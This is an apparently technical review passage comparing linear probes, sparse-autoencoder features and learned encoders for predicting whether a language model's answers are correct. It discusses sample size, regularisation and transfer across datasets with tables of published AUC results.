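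Kantamneni and colleagues wanted to avoid picking the luckiest of many SAE probes on the test set, so they imagined a practitioner with a "quiver" of methods who picks the one with the highest validation AUC and then uses it on the test set. They ran this procedure with the five baselines alone and again with the SAE probes added. The difference in test AUC is the practitioner's gain from adding the SAE probes.

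With up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Two further tests made the tasks harder, one by varying the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the other by varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain in any setting.

They also flipped up to half of the training labels. Since this corrupts the validation labels too, they skipped the selection step and compared penalised logistic regression directly with a 128-feature SAE probe. The raw probe did better on average. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated these tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

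Some details of the design helped the SAE probes. With very few examples, many methods had a perfect validation AUC, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of SAEs. They also used test scores when deciding which SAEs to include. But adding several SAE probes at once made it more likely that the selected probe did well only on the validation set. That can't explain the whole result, because SAE probes also had a lower average AUC than logistic regression when compared directly.

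Cho and colleagues' PLS probes peaked at 2 to 8 dimensions, but on almost all of these datasets the AUC of SAE probes kept rising as the number of features went from 1 to 512. The two results don't contradict each other, because the SAE probes had a penalty suited to discarding useless features and the tasks were different. They suggest that extra dimensions are not harmful in themselves when there is a suitable penalty and around a thousand labels.

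The PCA baseline may be more informative than the SAEs about whether to penalise or compress. With up to 1,024 examples, penalised logistic regression on the full activation most often had the highest test AUC, ahead of PCA regression. When labels were scarce, however, both methods were among the baselines. SAEs gave no gain there, which shows that some baseline did as well, but that baseline could have been PCA. The comparison also had no PLS probe, so it did not test the encoding for which Cho and colleagues report good results.

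Kantamneni and colleagues caution that better SAE probes may be possible, but that even a perfect set of features might help only a little because ordinary linear probes are already strong. Their tasks left little room for improvement. The raw probe had an AUC of at least 0.99 on 21 of the 46 datasets for which they list separate scores.

### The tasks that concern correctness

Only a handful of the 113 tasks test whether a probe can tell if an answer or statement is correct. They come from SciQ, TruthfulQA, PIQA (everyday physics), QuaRTz (qualitative reasoning) and CommonsenseQA 2.0. A task on how long or how often events happen may also count. In the other tasks, probes had to detect properties such as whether a headline mentions China, which programming language a file is in, whether a message is spam, or whether a sentence is grammatical. These properties may be represented much more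 plainly than correctness, so an average over all 113 tasks is weak evidence about correctness probes.

Two of the correctness tasks are among the 46 datasets with separate scores. On PIQA, the raw probe had an AUC of 0.885 and the better of two single-token SAE probes had 0.854. CommonsenseQA 2.0 was the only one of the 46 on which a single-token SAE probe scored higher, with 0.708 against 0.695 for the raw probe. That lead is too small to support a conclusion, but it shows why the overall average isn't enough to decide which probe is better for correctness.

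In all these tasks the model reads a text from the dataset. For answers that models wrote themselves, the best evidence on penalised raw probes comes from Yeats and colleagues, who tested models on 750 tool calls each. After they excluded models that made too many mistakes, 14 remained, with error rates between 9% and 16%. Each probe was trained on 70% of the calls, which included only about 46 to 86 errors. They left C at 1 for every probe, and the probes still had AUCs above 0.80 at most layers of most models. Probes on the 70-billion-parameter models scored about 0.06 higher on average than those on models of around 8 billion, even though they had longer activations and often fewer errors to learn from.

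These are good results for an untuned raw probe, but with only 20 to 37 errors in a test set, the AUC for any one model is uncertain by roughly ±0.10. A learned encoding might also have done better.

How well a probe works may depend a lot on how many errors it has to train on. Yeats and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Hermes-3, which other developers had trained from the same base model to use tools. The probes' AUCs were 0.90 to 0.95 for the Llama model and 0.72 to 0.83 for Hermes-3. They link the difference to the models' training. But the Llama model got 47% of its calls wrong, compared with 16% for Hermes-3, so its probe had nearly three times as many errors to learn from. Most of the Llama model's errors were also of one type, an argument in the wrong data format, which may be easy to detect.

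### One to ten positive examples

When a model is usually right, its errors are scarce. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) studied this kind of imbalance on two other problems, with spam and dishonesty as the positive classes. The first was detecting spam emails from Gemma-2-9B's activations. The second was detecting dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using a benchmark in which a prompt pressures the model to contradict its statements elsewhere.

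They tested four types of probe. The linear probe was a logistic regression with a ridge penalty and C fixed at 1. The SAE probe used the 1,024 features that differed most between the classes, which is too many to count as a small encoding. The centroid probe scored each activation by how much more similar its direction was to that of the average positive activation than to that of the average negative one. The attention probe learned how much weight to give each token. For the first three types, they tried four ways of combining a text's tokens into one vector.

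When each probe was trained on 1 to 10 positive examples, using many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) instead of an equal number raised the AUC of the five probes with the highest AUCs by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 on spam and 0.007 on honesty.

The difference-of-means rule suggests why the gain from extra negatives is limited. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, each class average contributes half of the noise in the weights, so even unlimited negatives remove only half of it. In the Gaussian example, that helps exactly as much as doubling both classes. With 50 or more positives, their average may already be precise enough that this makes little difference. Extra negatives can also help a penalised probe estimate which directions share noise, which requires no positives.

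Artificial positives had a similar effect. Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o mini write more spam based on the real examples, and a moderate amount helped about as much as doubling the number of real positives. Performance fell at ten or twenty times the original number, especially for the centroid probes, probably because the new emails were too alike and shifted the average. Artificial wrong answers would pose another problem, because the probes CH-Wang and colleagues trained on edited errors did poorly on errors the model made itself.

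The experiment supports using simple probes when there are very few positive examples, but it is indirect evidence about correctness. To separate dishonesty from ignorance, Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only spam examples that the model could classify itself and honesty questions that it answered correctly without pressure. A correctness probe has to detect the cases they removed, in which the model is wrong because it doesn't know the answer. Their main gains also come from adding negative examples, whatever the probe, so they don't show whether raw activations or encodings work better.

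### Choosing a penalty with no labels to spare

Supporters of encodings can reply that a penalty works only at the right strength, and that finding it takes validation labels, which are scarce when overfitting is worst. With 50 labelled answers, setting aside a fifth leaves ten for validation. If five are correct and five incorrect, an AUC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about ±0.29, far too wide to choose between two penalties. Cross-validation uses all 50 answers in turn, but the margin is still about ±0.12.

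The studies above ran into this problem. With three or fewer examples, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the penalty by its AUC on the training examples, which a raw probe usually separates perfectly whatever the penalty. Tyagi and Heimersheim held out no validation data in their main experiments, because they thought a practitioner with so few positives couldn't spare any. When they tuned C, they took the validation examples from a separate pool and left them out of the count of positives.

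No default penalty suits every case. Yeats and colleagues used C = 1, while Di Cicco's procedure selected C = 0.001 in every split where it used layer 30. The same C also becomes a weaker penalty as examples are added, because scikit-learn sums the loss over them. The length of a PLS encoding seems easier to guess. In Cho and colleagues' sweep over 11 models, always using three directions would have lowered AUC by at most 0.015 compared with the best length for each model. That sweep used more than a thousand labels, though, so three may not be a good default with only 50 labels.

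The choice of penalty may also matter less than this objection implies. In the equal-variance example with 200 labels and 4,096 dimensions, Dobriban and Wager's formulas imply that reducing the penalty from infinite to almost zero lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point. With 4,096 labels, the same change lowers accuracy from 89% to chance, but that many labels are plenty for tuning the penalty. Consistent with this, the logistic regression that Armstrong and colleagues trained on 200 activations did about as well as a difference of means, which has no penalty to tune.

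When variances are unequal, a badly chosen penalty can lower accuracy substantially even with few labels. In the earlier example with correlated entries, if there are 20 dimensions per label and the signal has squared length 10, a very weak penalty gives an accuracy of about 86%. An infinite penalty, which is equivalent to using the difference of means and needs no tuning, gives about 76%.

Compressing the activations with PCA or PLS reduces the need for validation labels but doesn't remove it, because choosing the number of directions still requires some. An encoder whose encoding length and directions were already fixed on other data would leave all the scarce labels for training the final probe.

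## The case for an encoder trained on many labelled answers

Most of the probes and encodings discussed so far use a single token's activation. Training shapes that activation to predict the next tokens rather than to summarise how the answer went, even when the token is at the end of the answer. In a solution thousands of tokens long, the activation may contain little information about a doubtful step near the beginning.

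Ghasemabadi and Niu argue that correctness is a property of the whole generated answer. On this view, a useful encoding has to summarise all the tokens, and learning to do that takes tens of thousands of answers marked right or wrong. Labelling that many answers can be cheap if a program marks them. For the largest language model they used, which has 20 billion parameters, generating the answers and training their encoder, Gnosis, took about 12 hours on two GPUs and cost about $25.

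Gnosis was trained on up to 68,000 answers, and an activation in the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, has 2,048 numbers, so there are about 33 labels per dimension. At that ratio, the train-test gap in the earlier Gaussian example would be below half a percentage point even without an encoding. Compression is still needed because answers vary in length and an ordinary classifier needs an input of fixed size. The input would also be very large without compression, since a 12,000-token answer has about 25 million numbers in the last layer alone.

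### From a whole answer to one score

Gnosis computes its score in six steps:

1. It pools the last layer's activations into 192 positions and reduces each position to 192 numbers. For a text of 12,000 tokens, each position covers about 62 of them.
2. Convolutions combine neighbouring positions at several distances, which picks up local changes along the text.
3. Attention layers combine information from all the positions, and a final pooling step condenses the result into one descriptor.
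4. Separately, Gnosis shrinks each attention map to a grid of 256 × 256, using one layer in five. It describes each grid with a small image network and fixed statistics, such as how much attention goes to nearby tokens.
5. It arranges these descriptions by layer and attention head, combines them, and pools them into another descriptor.
6. A small network turns the two descriptors into a probability that the answer is correct.

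The pooling in steps 3 and 5 uses learned weights. In simplified form, the encoder learns a vector q and gives position i, whose vector is xᵢ, the weight

aᵢ = e^(q·xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(q·xⱼ)

The summary is then Σ aᵢxᵢ. Suppose only one of the 192 positions contains a sign of an error. Plain averaging would give that position a weight of 0.5%. If q·x is 6 there and 0 at the others, its weight is 68%. Learning which q picks out such positions requires labelled answers.

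The hidden-state encoder has 2.6 million of Gnosis's 5 million parameters, and the attention encoder has 1.4 million. Ghasemabadi and Niu don't give the length of either descriptor. Before the final pooling, the hidden-state encoder uses 192 × 192 = 36,864 numbers, 18 times as many as in one activation of Qwen3-1.7B. Gnosis's encoding is therefore small compared with a whole answer, but we can learn little from it about encodings of three or eight numbers.

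### What the ablations separate

On Qwen3-1.7B, Ghasemabadi and Niu compared Gnosis with a small neural network that uses only the activation of the final answer token, a design they took from Zhang and colleagues. They also trained versions of Gnosis with only one of the two encoders. The AUCs were:

| Input | Mathematics | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer token | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
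| Last-layer activations, all tokens | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Attention maps | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Both (Gnosis) | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The full version beats the single-token probe by 0.09 to 0.16. Most of this gain does not depend on the attention maps, since the encoder that uses only activations achieves all of it on TriviaQA, two-thirds in mathematics and about four-fifths on MMLU-Pro (a test of academic knowledge). Some of the gain could come from differences in training, because Ghasemabadi and Niu don't describe how they trained or tuned the single-token probe.

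Further ablations help separate the benefit of using every token from the benefit of learning how to compress them. The ablation scores appear to be for mathematics, because the full encoder's 0.92 matches its mathematics score in the table above.

| Hidden-state encoder | Parameters (millions) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens, then a small network | 0.7 | 0.82 |
| No attention layers before the final pooling | 1.3 | 0.85 |
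| Plain averaging as the final pooling | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| No convolutions | 2.4 | 0.89 |
| 96 numbers per position | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| 96 positions | 2.6 | 0.89 |
| Full version (192 of each) | 2.6 | 0.92 |
| 384 numbers per position | 9.3 | 0.92 |
| 384 positions | 2.6 | 0.92 |

How the encoder combines the tokens matters much more than having access to all of them. The network that averages all the tokens scores 0.82, below the 0.86 of the probe that uses just one. The full encoder scores 0.10 higher than the averaging network with the same activations.

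The table shows no benefit from tighter compression. Halving the number of positions or the numbers per position lowered the AUC, and doubling either left it unchanged. If Gnosis did well because a narrow encoding excluded noise, the wider versions should have done worse. However, Ghasemabadi and Niu didn't vary the length of the final descriptor, where the compression is greatest. There are fewer than 200 competition mathematics problems, so the differences of 0.03 may be noise, but the difference of 0.10 is less likely to be.

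On mathematics and TriviaQA, Gnosis was nearly as accurate given the first 40% of an answer as given all of it, even though it was trained only on complete answers. A mathematical solution has often not reached its result by then, so part of the signal is probably how hard the problem is for the model.

Gnosis's advantage over simpler signals also varies between models. On TriviaQA, the entropy of the model's output probabilities had an AUC of 0.64 for Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 0.87 for Gnosis. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, entropy had an AUC of 0.79 and Gnosis had 0.83.

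### Fifteen encoders and a greedy search

A similar experiment on short answers gives another chance to separate the two effects. In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) trained a set of encoders called BEATRICE on Qwen3.5-9B's answers to 30,000 questions, most of which require combining several facts. They had a larger model judge each answer three times with different instructions and kept only the answers on which all three verdicts agreed, which excluded 2.3%.

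BEATRICE uses four families of signals, all recorded at every token:

- the activation at layer 17, which did best on validation data
- five numbers from the output probabilities, including the chosen token's probability and the entropy
- the size of each layer's updates to the activation, and how far each update raises or lowers the chosen token's score
- how much attention passes between the question, the answer and any supplied passage, and how concentrated it is

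Liu and colleagues trained one encoder for each of the 15 non-empty combinations of the four families of signals. Each encoder joins its signals at each token and passes them through a convolutional network with 128 outputs per token. It then takes the maximum and average of each output separately over the question and the answer, which gives 256 numbers for each. A small network turns these numbers into a probability.

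A greedy search then chooses which encoders to combine. It starts with none, adds whichever encoder raises the validation AUC most, and stops when the best addition raises it by less than 0.0005. When Qwen3.5-9B answered from memory ("closed-book"), the search selected three encoders, all of which included the activations. A final network combines their encodings and scores.

The AUCs on new questions from the training datasets are below. The small network is a reimplementation of the probe by Azaria and Mitchell.

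| Method | Closed-book | With supporting passages |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, last token | 0.787 | 0.883 |
| Small network, average over tokens | 0.795 | 0.892 |
| One encoder, activations only | 0.834 | 0.929 |
| Selected encoders without activations | 0.832 | 0.910 |
| Selected encoders, all signals (BEATRICE) | 0.839 | 0.932 |

As with Gnosis, the large improvement comes from replacing a simple summary with a learned one. Averaging over tokens adds less than 0.01 to the single-token score, and the activations-only encoder adds nearly 0.04 more. Some of that gain may come from other differences between the networks, such as their size. Liu and colleagues didn't test encodings of other lengths, so we can't tell from these scores whether compression itself helped.

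Adding the other three families helped little on these datasets. When Liu and colleagues compared closed-book scores on the same answers, BEATRICE beat the activations-only encoder by 0.007 (95% interval 0.000 to 0.014). The encoders that used no activations came within 0.002 of the activations-only encoder, so a learned encoding of token probabilities, update sizes and attention can be nearly as good as a learned encoding of activations.

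BEATRICE's advantage over earlier methods was also smaller on another language model, Gemma 4 E4B, where its closed-book validation AUC was 0.952, compared with 0.944 for the best earlier method.

Two further tests raise doubts about how much the closed-book score depends on the answer. When Liu and colleagues removed the answer tokens' signals and retrained, the AUC fell only from 0.839 to 0.831. Removing the question's signals instead lowered it to 0.837. Most of the score was available without the answer's activations, but the question's signals still contained some information about the answer because they include how much attention the question receives from it.

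In the other test, Liu and colleagues trained a 110-million-parameter language model to predict correctness only from the text of the question and answer, and it scored 0.831. A high score on new questions from the same datasets may therefore come largely from recognising which kinds of question Qwen3.5-9B tends to get wrong. On closed-book TriviaQA, which was not used for training, the text classifier scored 0.765 and BEATRICE 0.874, so the internal signals contain information that the text classifier missed.

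### A hidden layer on one activation

The effect of learned compression is easier to isolate when both methods use a single activation. A neural network with one hidden layer is an encoder followed by a logistic probe:

z = max(0, Ah + c), p(correct) = σ(w·z + b)

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, compared a network of this form, with 256 numbers in z, against a penalised linear probe. Both used one activation from the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. For mathematics, the label was whether the most common of five answers was correct. For code, it was whether at least one of five programs passed. Some of the AUCs were:

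| Model and task | Linear probe | 256-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning, mathematics | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning, mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning, mathematics | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning, code | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, code | 0.91 | 0.56 |
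| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, code | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The linear probe scored higher in 11 of the 15 comparisons of this kind, the network scored higher in three, and one was a tie. The network's largest win, 0.76 against 0.64, is an average over three benchmarks, and its lead comes entirely from AIME 2025, where it scored 0.858 and the linear probe 0.375. The linear probe was ahead on the other two, by 0.855 to 0.823 on MATH and 0.680 to 0.610 on GSM8K. GPT-OSS-20B got only two of the 30 AIME problems wrong. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest from this win that longer reasoning makes the signal less linear, but the win depends on where each probe ranked those two problems.

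A win of 0.75 to 0.68 in average AUC on single answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B is also hard to interpret. That model solved none of the AIME 2025 problems, and AUC is undefined when every answer is wrong, so it is unclear what the average includes.

The network's worst result, 0.56 against 0.91, came from a dataset with 458 training problems. An activation of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B has 2,048 numbers, so the encoder's matrix A alone has more than 500,000 weights. Overfitting is a plausible explanation, but on the 7B version of the model the network did almost as well as the linear probe, so this training run may just have failed.

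With more training data, the network and the linear probe scored closer together, but the network had no clear lead. With 6,000 training problems from MATH, the network scored 0.846 and the linear probe 0.845 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and they scored 0.834 and 0.838 on the 1.5B version. Both were also trained on 640 problems from another mathematics competition to predict how often GPT-OSS-20B would succeed at high reasoning effort. The linear probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the true success rates, compared with 0.11 for the network's.

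Compressing one activation with a learned, non-linear encoder therefore rarely helped, even with thousands of labels. This result and the Gnosis ablations suggest that the larger encoders gain mainly from learning how to combine tokens. The comparison isn't exact, because Lugoloobi and colleagues used activations from before the answer, while the other researchers also used the answer itself.

### Whether it takes tens of thousands of labels

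A simpler method also uses many tokens, but needs far fewer labels and no encoder. In *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) recorded activations at five layers for the last 16 tokens of each answer by Llama 3.1 8B, which gave 80 vectors of 4,096 numbers per answer. They trained boosted decision trees to predict correctness from one vector, its layer and its position, and averaged the 80 predictions to score an answer. In their early tests, the trees did better than logistic regression and a small neural network.

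Each type of problem had its own classifier, trained with 1,000 questions and about 5,000 answers. These classifiers were compared with two reward models, which are language models trained to judge answers. Each reward model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on more than 250,000 examples.

| Benchmark | Averaged trees | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
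| MATH500 (competition problems) | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Linear equations | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Averaging the predictions avoids the problem with averaging activations, because the classifier processes each activation before it is combined with the others. Piotrowski and colleagues don't compare the average with the best single token on the same answers, so it's uncertain how much averaging helps. They also used different models and problems from the Gnosis and BEATRICE tests, so the results can't establish which method is better. Still, their results show that using many tokens can work with 5,000 labelled answers instead of 30,000 or more.

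The choice of training answers may matter as well as their number. Piotrowski and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. On GSM8K answers generated without randomness, classifiers trained on the same kind of answer had an average AUC of 0.742, while those trained on answers generated at a temperature of 1.1 had 0.786. The second group also had eight training answers per question instead of one, which may explain part of the gain. Piotrowski and colleagues suggest that having both right and wrong answers to the same question helps. Ghasemabadi and Niu had each model answer every mathematics problem twice for a similar reason.

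Neither Ghasemabadi and Niu nor Liu and colleagues report how their encoders perform with smaller training sets. Their results therefore don't show how many labels such an encoder needs, or at what training-set size it starts to beat a penalised linear probe. If only 200 labelled answers are available, an encoder with millions of weights would almost certainly have to be trained on answers to other questions.

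## Whether small encodings transfer better to new tasks

An encoder trained on answers to other questions helps only if what it learned still holds for the new ones. A probe can fail on a new dataset because it fitted noise in its training examples, and more labels from the same source fix this. Extra labels don't help if the probe learned a cue that predicts correctness only in the training dataset, such as wrong answers being longer than right ones, because the cue also predicts the added labels.

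### Noise and dataset-specific cues

To compare the two failures, add a cue to the earlier Gaussian example. An activation from the training dataset is now

h = y(μ + ν) + z

where μ is a signal present in every dataset and ν is a cue, at right angles to μ, that exists only in this one. Let m and s be the squared lengths of μ and ν. The difference-of-means rule learns μ + ν plus estimation noise, so on new answers from the same dataset

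accuracy ≈ Φ( (m + s) / √(m + s + d/n) )

In a dataset without the cue, the top of the fraction shrinks to m, but the bottom stays the same. If the cue is reversed there (right answers are now the longer ones), the top becomes m − s. With 4,096 dimensions, m = 1 and s = 3, the accuracies are:

| Labels | Training | Same dataset | New dataset, no cue | New dataset, cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
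| 200 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 100,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

A rule that used only μ would score 0.84 in every dataset. As labels are added, the train-test gap shrinks from 0.21 to zero, but accuracy without the cue never exceeds 0.69 and accuracy with a reversed cue gets worse. The gap can't be used to detect the problem because the training and test answers both contain the cue.

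PLS would keep the cue in this example because the cue covaries with the training labels more than μ does. An encoder that keeps both directions can help only by removing noise. With 200 labels, removing all the noise would raise accuracy when the cue is absent from 0.58 to 0.69.

The same thing happens with real data on tasks other than predicting correctness. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict the language level of learners' essays from nine collections. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the official levels, the probes averaged 0.587 on held-out essays from the same collections, but 0.379 on a collection left out of training. Their lead over a classifier that used only essay, sentence and word length fell from 0.141 to 0.043.

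### Five dimensions against 3,584

Cho and colleagues made the most direct comparison of widths. They trained linear probes on TruthfulQA activations from Qwen2-7B, using either all 3,584 numbers or five PLS dimensions, and tested both on three other datasets. The average AUCs over four runs were:

| Test dataset | 3,584 dimensions | 5 PLS dimensions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
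| CommonsenseQA | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| FEVER | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.10 |

Noise alone probably doesn't explain the full-width probe's failure, because in the paper's main results a full-width probe on the same model scored 0.94 on new TruthfulQA questions. Cho and colleagues think that the probe memorises patterns specific to TruthfulQA and that PLS discards them. But PLS keeps whatever covaries most with the TruthfulQA labels, including any strong cue specific to that dataset, so their explanation must be incomplete.

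The two-number example used earlier to explain PLS suggests another reason small encodings could transfer better. In that example, subtracting the second number from the first cancelled the noise they shared. If the second number is still noise in a new dataset but is unrelated to the noise in the first, subtracting it adds noise and the AUC falls to 0.84. The plain difference of means, which ignores the second number, stays at 0.92. A weakly penalised full-width probe makes many corrections of this kind, each dependent on how the noise in TruthfulQA happens to be correlated, while five PLS dimensions make only a few.

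If that is the reason, a stronger penalty might have produced some of the same gain by moving the probe towards the difference of means. Cho and colleagues fixed C at 0.1, a weak penalty for 3,584 standardised numbers, and report no tuning. If the training activations barely overlapped with one another, the probe could give every training label a probability of about 0.99, even if the labels were random. Di Cicco's tuning procedure often selected a penalty a hundred times stronger. Tuning on held-out TruthfulQA answers might not have helped, though, because corrections that work only on TruthfulQA would still improve results on those answers.

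The scores also differ between the paper's tables. In another table, a five-dimensional probe trained on TruthfulQA with the same model scores 0.68 on CommonsenseQA instead of 0.61, and 0.72 on FEVER instead of 0.79. The gains of 0.14 are twice as large as these differences of 0.07, but the gain of 0.10 on FEVER is not much larger. The comparison covers only one model and one training dataset, so it is suggestive at best.

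### A comparison with a tuned penalty

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) compared a much smaller encoding with a raw probe whose penalty the researchers did tune. The probes predicted whether the model has the information it needs to answer a question (answerability). This is related to correctness, but a model can still get an answerable question wrong.

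The encoding was one of about 131,000 features in an SAE trained on Gemma 2's activations. Heindrich and colleagues chose the feature using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which some questions have no answer in the passage. They trained the raw probe on the same examples and used five-fold cross-validation to choose among 26 regularization penalties. On new SQuAD questions, the raw probe was about 90% accurate and the best single features were about 80% accurate.

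Neither method was consistently better on other datasets. With activations from layer 31, the results were:

- **Equations, some with an undefined variable:** several features and the raw probe did well.
- **Another set of passages and questions:** a few of the top features matched the raw probe.
- **Questions about the age of a real or invented celebrity:** a few features did well, and the raw probe did badly.
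- **Yes-or-no questions about a passage:** the features did badly.

The raw probe's accuracy on the other datasets also varied a lot when Heindrich and colleagues retrained it on ten different samples of SQuAD, even though its weights were very similar each time. Combining up to five SAE features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets.

For each dataset, a feature chosen using that dataset's labels reached more than 80% accuracy on it. So useful features existed, but selecting with SQuAD labels didn't find the ones that worked on other datasets. Features selected with one dataset's labels can rely on cues specific to that dataset.

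### Training on several datasets at once

The five-dimensional encoding beat the full-width probe on Qwen2-7B, but neither predicted correctness well on SciQ or CommonsenseQA. Cho and colleagues got much larger improvements by changing the training data. They trained five-dimensional probes either on TruthfulQA alone or jointly on three datasets, and always tested them on a dataset left out of training. In the table below, the last two columns show the mean AUC across SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER.

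| Model | TruthfulQA, trained on itself | Other datasets, trained on TruthfulQA | Other datasets, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.750 | 0.501 | 0.538 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.751 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.924 | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.877 | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |
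| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.799 |

Compression to five dimensions isn't enough to make a probe transfer. With TruthfulQA as the only training dataset, average transfer scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. Joint training raised them to between 0.73 and 0.91 on the five instruction-tuned models, an average gain of 0.25. Mistral 7B's gain of 0.41 is uncertain because its transfer scores had a standard deviation of about 0.20 between runs. Without Mistral, the average gain is 0.21.

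The GPT-2 models gained at most 0.05. They are smaller than the other models and are not instruction-tuned, and Cho and colleagues point out that the experiment can't separate these two explanations. The GPT-2 models also had less signal to transfer, since even a probe trained on SciQ itself scored only 0.58 to 0.64 on them.

The larger models did have a correctness signal in each dataset. An eight-dimensional encoder fitted separately to SciQ, FEVER and CommonsenseQA gave AUCs of 0.79 to 0.96 on the instruction-tuned models. Cho and colleagues conclude that the correctness direction differs between datasets, so a probe must be trained on several datasets to find a direction that works more widely.

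HaluEval, a dataset of correct and made-up answers, is the most extreme case. Across six models, probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUCs between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, while probes trained on HaluEval itself had AUCs of at least 0.98. The two probe directions are almost at right angles (absolute cosine 0.08), which would normally give an AUC near 0.5. An AUC of 0.18 means that wrong answers tend to lie further towards the "correct" end of the TruthfulQA direction than correct ones do, as with the reversed cue above.

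HaluEval probably contains a strong cue that the other datasets lack. Probes on GPT-2, a weak model, scored only 0.58 on SciQ and 0.55 on CommonsenseQA after training on those datasets, but 0.98 on HaluEval. A difference in how the right and wrong answers were written would explain this better than GPT-2's knowledge of the facts. Cho and colleagues leave HaluEval out of their transfer averages because its format is so different. Including it would lower Qwen2-7B's average in their detailed results from 0.69 to 0.58.

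Joint training may help partly because it uses more labels and can include a dataset similar to the test dataset, not only because the training data are varied. When SciQ is the test dataset, the training data include CommonsenseQA, which also has short answers to multiple-choice questions and is probably more like SciQ than TruthfulQA is. A probe trained on CommonsenseQA alone might have done nearly as well, but Cho and colleagues don't report that test.

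The joint probe also did not beat the model's own "Yes" probability, which needs no labels. On Qwen2-7B, the probe averaged 0.905 on the three datasets, compared with 0.936 for the "Yes" probability.

### Forty-one training datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind BEATRICE, had tested the effect of dataset variety on a larger scale in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They assembled 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, each supplying correct and incorrect answers, and kept eight datasets from three kinds of task for testing. Their probe took as input the joined outputs of selected attention heads in Llama 2 7B, which can total several thousand numbers.

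They first trained on TruthfulQA alone, with these accuracies:

| Method | TruthfulQA (%) | Eight other datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 77.1 | 50.7 |
| Logistic regression | 82.3 | 54.4 |
| Fine-tuning the whole language model | 79.5 | 56.5 |
| Asking the model, no probe | 63.0 | 63.3 |

The difference of means, in effect a one-dimensional encoding, transferred worst. Fine-tuning, which adjusts billions of weights, transferred best of the three trained methods, although all three did worse than asking the model. If a narrower classifier were enough to prevent learning TruthfulQA's cues, the order should have been reversed.

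Training on the other 41 datasets raised accuracy on the eight test datasets to about 70%, without reducing the probe to a few dimensions. Liu and colleagues found that the number of datasets mattered more than the number of examples. The probe did well with an average of only ten examples per dataset, or roughly 400 in total. Someone who can label only a few hundred answers may therefore gain more by drawing them from many kinds of question than from one.

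Accuracy can understate how well a probe transfers, however, because it depends on the threshold as well as on how the probe ranks answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a direction on trivia questions answered by Ministral 8B and applied it to questions about which country a city is in. Its AUC was 0.84, but its accuracy was 50% with the threshold from the trivia questions. A direction and threshold fitted to the city questions reached 77%. Some probes that seem to fail in the table above may have ranked answers better than their accuracies suggest.

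### From trivia to word problems

The joint-training experiments used supplied answers, but Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied answers that four language models wrote themselves, across ten datasets. They placed a linear probe at the token where the model states its answer, which may be mid-sentence. For one version of Mistral 7B, moving the probe there from the last token raised its AUC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics.

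Even these improved probes transferred only between tasks that call for similar skills, such as recalling facts. Between other tasks, they did no better than the model's token scores, and sometimes worse. Orgad and colleagues call the signal "skill-specific" and conclude that language models encode several distinct notions of truth. A transferred probe can beat chance without improving on token scores. For the Mistral model, the lowest token score within the stated answer predicted correctness on trivia with an AUC of 0.75.

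The trivia experiments by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues show a similar divide. They trained a difference-of-means probe on activations recorded before the model answered TriviaQA questions, then tested it on five other datasets. For comparison, they trained logistic regression and boosted decision trees to predict the same labels from a text embedding of the question, which a separate model computes without using the language model's activations. The AUCs below are averages over six language models.

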